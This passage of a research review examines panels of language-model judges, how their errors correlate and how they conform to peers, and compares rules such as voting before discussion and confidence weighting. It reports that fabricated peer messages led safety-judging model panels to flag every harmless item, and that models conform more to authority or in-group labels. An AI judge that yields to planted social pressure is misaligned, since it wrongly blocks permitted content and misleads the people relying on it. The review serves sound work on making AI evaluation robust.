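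| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The tasks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. On a panel of nine, a correct minority of two may face seven judges who all made the same mistake. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of the 51 errors may be disputable, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently.

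Better models don't necessarily make better panels. On one of the two datasets, the three frontier judges in the table were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since Gemini models correlated with one another about as much as models from different providers did. Frontier models shared few errors with small open models (correlation 0.07). In *SynthAVE*, using judges from different model families did help, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

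The effective number of voters doesn't predict accuracy, however. Independence helps more when no member is reliable alone. On the first dataset, a vote among the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On the second, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

### What each rule protects and costs

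The table compares seven rules that a developer could impose on a panel. Most are compatible with one another.

| Rule | What it protects | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot before discussion | Every member's original answer | Corrects nobody by itself | Models |
| Secret ballot | Members who would avoid dissenting in public | Dissenters can't find allies | People and models, though the models were only told about privacy |
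| Hidden identities | Members facing prestigious or like-minded peers | Hides who is reliable | Models, for the effect of labels |
| Sparse communication | Small groups of dissenters | Good arguments spread slowly | People alone, for the survival of minorities |
| Mixed model families | Answers that one family would miss | Weak members may outvote strong ones | Models |
| Confidence weighting | Minorities with good reason to be sure | Rewards confident mistakes | People and models |
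| Permission to deadlock | Members who still disagree at the end | Leaves questions unanswered | People and models |

The case for voting before discussion is particularly strong. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open models from five families judge whether content was safe. When the models voted alone, the panel wrongly flagged 22% of harmless items. When each model first read a message in which six invented peers called the item unsafe, the panel flagged every harmless item, including a question about how to gut a fish that all six models had called safe on their own. Mixing model families did not help, because the message pushed all the models the same way.

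Part of that increase came from asking the models again, since the panel flagged 43% of harmless items even when the peers were present but abstained. When peers urged a switch, models changed to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time, so a lone member who correctly judges an item harmless is unlikely to persuade the rest of such a panel.

Secrecy and anonymity have weaker support. Most of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested conformed more when the prompt said other participants would see their answers. A promise of privacy is easy to add, but that experiment had no real voting panel, and the effect of secrecy on human juries depended on jury size. The same researchers found that models conformed about 15% more when the prompt described the peers as authorities such as scientists or judges, and up to 60% more when it placed them in the model's own group. Hiding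 such labels should therefore help. Hiding that the peers are AI systems might increase conformity, because models conformed less to "chatbots" than to unnamed "participants".

Under sparse communication, each member reads only some of the others. The reason to expect this to help minorities comes from the human mock juries that first met in two groups of three, where the dissenters briefly had a majority. In a small test on models that forecast inflation, *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) found that the wording of answers varied most when the models couldn't read one another. The protocol that produced the most agreement silenced the lowest-ranked member each round. That is risky if the ranking is wrong, and the study measured only agreement, not accuracy.

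Confidence weighting is the only one of these rules that lets an outnumbered side win the vote outright. It works only if confidence tracks accuracy, and the raw scores in Carro and colleagues' uniform panels barely did. Correct minority members averaged 81.5 out of 100 and wrong ones 78.7, so one correct juror could hardly outweigh two wrong ones. After the researchers rescaled the scores and used them to weight the votes, panels of seven were right 63% of the time even before the debate, compared with 53% for panels of three, probably because confident minorities won more often. But weighting can't make up for errors that judges share. Kohli found that weighting judges by their accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between what the panel achieved and what independent judges would have achieved.

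A panel that is allowed to deadlock can leave many questions unanswered. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 91% of those, compared with 72% overall. A panel that answered only when unanimous would have left the other 681 unanswered, including 430 that a majority vote would have got right, and it would still have given 29 wrong answers.
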